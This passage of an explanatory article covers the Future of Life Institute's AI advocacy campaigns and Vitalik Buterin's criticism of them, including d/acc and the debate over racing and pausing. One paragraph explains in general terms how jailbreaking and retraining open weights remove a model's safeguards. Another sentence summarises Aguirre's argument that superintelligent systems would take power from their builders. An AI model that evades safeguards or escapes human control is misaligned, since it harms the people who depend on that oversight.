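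In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The laboratories did not pause, but the letter brought FLI far more attention than its grants had. The letter can't have cost much, since FLI spent under $1 million on marketing in all of 2023.

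FLI also lobbied in Brussels for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. In 2024 it spent $1.57 million on policy work in Europe and $852,000 on communications there. It classed only $36,665 of its European spending as lobbying, and it paid outside lobbyists $277,827 worldwide. These sums look small partly because US tax law counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, which usually excludes advising regulators and publishing policy research. Most of what FLI spent on trying to influence governments therefore appears under other headings.

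By autumn 2025 FLI was asking for much more than a six-month pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. FLI counts 134,015 signatures. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

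The advertising followed in February 2026. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that FLI could spend up to $8 million on a campaign called Protect What's Human, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That maximum is more than FLI spent on all its marketing in 2025. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online adverts.

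US charities may not support or oppose candidates, and the adverts argue for safety rules in general. But FLI launched them in an election year, partly to respond to political committees funded by the technology industry, and it promised to show where policymakers were "at odds with their constituents".

In March 2026 FLI and a coalition of conservative, progressive and religious groups published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its demands include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). That month Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. FLI later brought more than 650 people to Washington for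 a one-day Pro-Human Assembly. After the November midterm elections, its head of US policy said in Kleinman's *Statement* (2026) that the movement was winning.

### How much does the gift explain?

FLI was campaigning years before Buterin's donation. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, and the *Slaughterbots* films, which dramatise the danger of small autonomous weapons. The first film came out in 2017, when FLI spent less than $2 million. Open letters are also cheap, so FLI could probably have published its 2023 letter without Buterin's money.

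The timing also suggests that the gift was not the only thing that changed FLI. FLI had $537 million at the end of 2021, but its marketing budget was still small two years later. The big increases came in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had made voters and politicians care about AI. FLI could have bought television adverts in 2022, but few people would have understood them.

Other AI safety groups moved in the same direction. ControlAI, a British non-profit, began paying popular YouTube creators to talk about the dangers of AI. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper called such videos a change of strategy for a movement whose donors had funded non-profits for the previous decade. FLI's unlisted grants in 2025 may have helped pay for other groups'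 campaigns, so the comparison is imperfect, but it seems likely that FLI would have turned towards the public in any case.

Without the gift, FLI could not have paid for all this. At its 2015 to 2019 average, $8 million would have covered almost four years of FLI's total spending. The gift therefore explains most of the scale of FLI's advocacy, perhaps some of its boldness, and much less of its direction.

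### Buterin's objections

Buterin published his criticism on X on 13 March 2026, about a month after the adverts began. He wrote that posts often mentioned his donation and linked him to FLI's policy actions, and that he wanted to "make clear the record" (EtherWorld, *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*). He had already raised his concerns with FLI several times.

By then, figures in Silicon Valley and the White House had accused FLI of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. Buterin, by contrast, agrees that AI could be extremely dangerous, but he objects to how FLI is trying to reduce the danger.

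Buterin wrote that FLI had moved away from the 2021 roadmap and towards cultural and political action. The accounts support him on the direction of the change, although FLI was still funding nuclear research in 2024 and grants were its largest expense in 2025. His deeper worry is "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools", which he thinks easily provokes a backlash and can produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even when nobody intends that.

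He gives biosafety as an example. He says FLI's main approach is to build safeguards into AI models and the machines that make DNA, to prevent their use in making a dangerous pathogen. Users can get around a model's safeguards by "jailbreaking" it, which means wording a request so that the model complies. Users who have a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also retrain it to remove the safeguards.

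According to quotations in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*, Buterin fears that making safety depend on refusals will lead to calls to ban open-source AI, because anyone with a model's weights can remove the refusals. He fears that would be followed by support for "one good-guy AI company" to dominate the world while everyone else stays behind, which would give the countries shut out every reason to resist.

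The first step is convincing, because a government that relies on refusals has to worry about models whose refusals it can't protect. The second step is much less certain, since a government could restrict open models without choosing a favourite company. Choosing one is also far from what FLI asks for. FLI wants to stop every company from building superintelligence, and it refuses money from all of them.

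Buterin argues that technology regulations often exempt national security agencies, which can be among the most dangerous users. He gave pandemic leaks from government laboratories as an example, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026). This point applies more directly to FLI's proposals, because a ban on superintelligence that exempted military programmes would leave governments racing each other.

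### FLI's side

FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, had defended the campaign a month earlier, in Hardin's announcement. He said it "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human", and compared AI safety rules with existing standards for other powerful industries. On that view, regulating AI is ordinary government, not a step towards authoritarian control. FLI also argued that the technology industry was already spending heavily on the elections. Without FLI, there would still have been big pools of money in AI politics, nearly all of them on the other side.

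FLI shares the fear of concentrated power. In his study *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent systems would take power from the people who built them, so no company or country could use them to dominate the rest. If he is right, backing one good company would be pointless as well as unfair.

Buterin praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration for uniting people across political and national lines around keeping humans in charge. He also welcomed FLI's research on concentration of power and wished the organisation well. He agreed with many of FLI's stated goals but doubted that well-funded political action was a safe way to achieve them.

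Neither FLI nor Buterin can yet point to a decisive result. Kleinman's statement about the midterms is FLI's assessment of its own campaign, and success with American voters would not answer the question Buterin raised about the rest of the world.

### What Buterin favours instead

Buterin calls his own approach d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people and share them openly, so that everyone becomes harder to attack and nobody gains control over the rest. His examples include air filtration, early pandemic detection and secure computer hardware. Shortly before his post, he set aside about $40 million for such work, nearly as much as FLI spent in 2025.

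The argument behind it is partly historical. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he said that island powers could be open and democratic because islands are easy to defend, while peoples of the Mongolian steppe, where attack was easy, had to conquer or be conquered. He thinks better defences would make freer politics possible.

Another overlap between FLI and Buterin is that FLI's largest contractor in 2024 was working on computer security, which is close to one of his priorities.

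He returned to the subject in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), an essay of 28 November that answers the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that employees who think their AI company is recklessly endangering the world should resign and publicly explain why. Alexander opposes this and wants to keep open another option called Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety race ahead of the others, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

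Plan C closely resembles the outcome Buterin warned FLI about in March. His main objection is that people should act in ways that would still work if everyone did the same. Any laboratory can decide it is the responsible one, and if several do, each will see the others as a threat and speed up. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also doubts whether anyone can align such a system and whether the leader could keep control under that much pressure.

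In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that Plan C was never his first choice. He would prefer a pause that everyone agreed to, including governments, which is fairly close to what FLI wants. His second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety.

Buterin's own proposals would spread control of AI more widely. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 5 December 2026) reports that he favours public access to models, widely available defensive tools, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their weights, because otherwise most countries would depend on a few firms. He also doubts that plans to share the wealth from AI would give people outside those firms' home countries any enforceable claim to it.

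Open weights are also the weakest part of his case. They help people build defences, but attackers can download them too, and nobody can recall them. D/acc depends on defenders getting more out of the same technology than attackers do, and quickly enough. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in the essay's arguments, and its last part covers what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open weights. His suggested "transparent sandbox", which seems to belong there, would split a powerful model's weights between several countries so that no single organisation held a complete copy.
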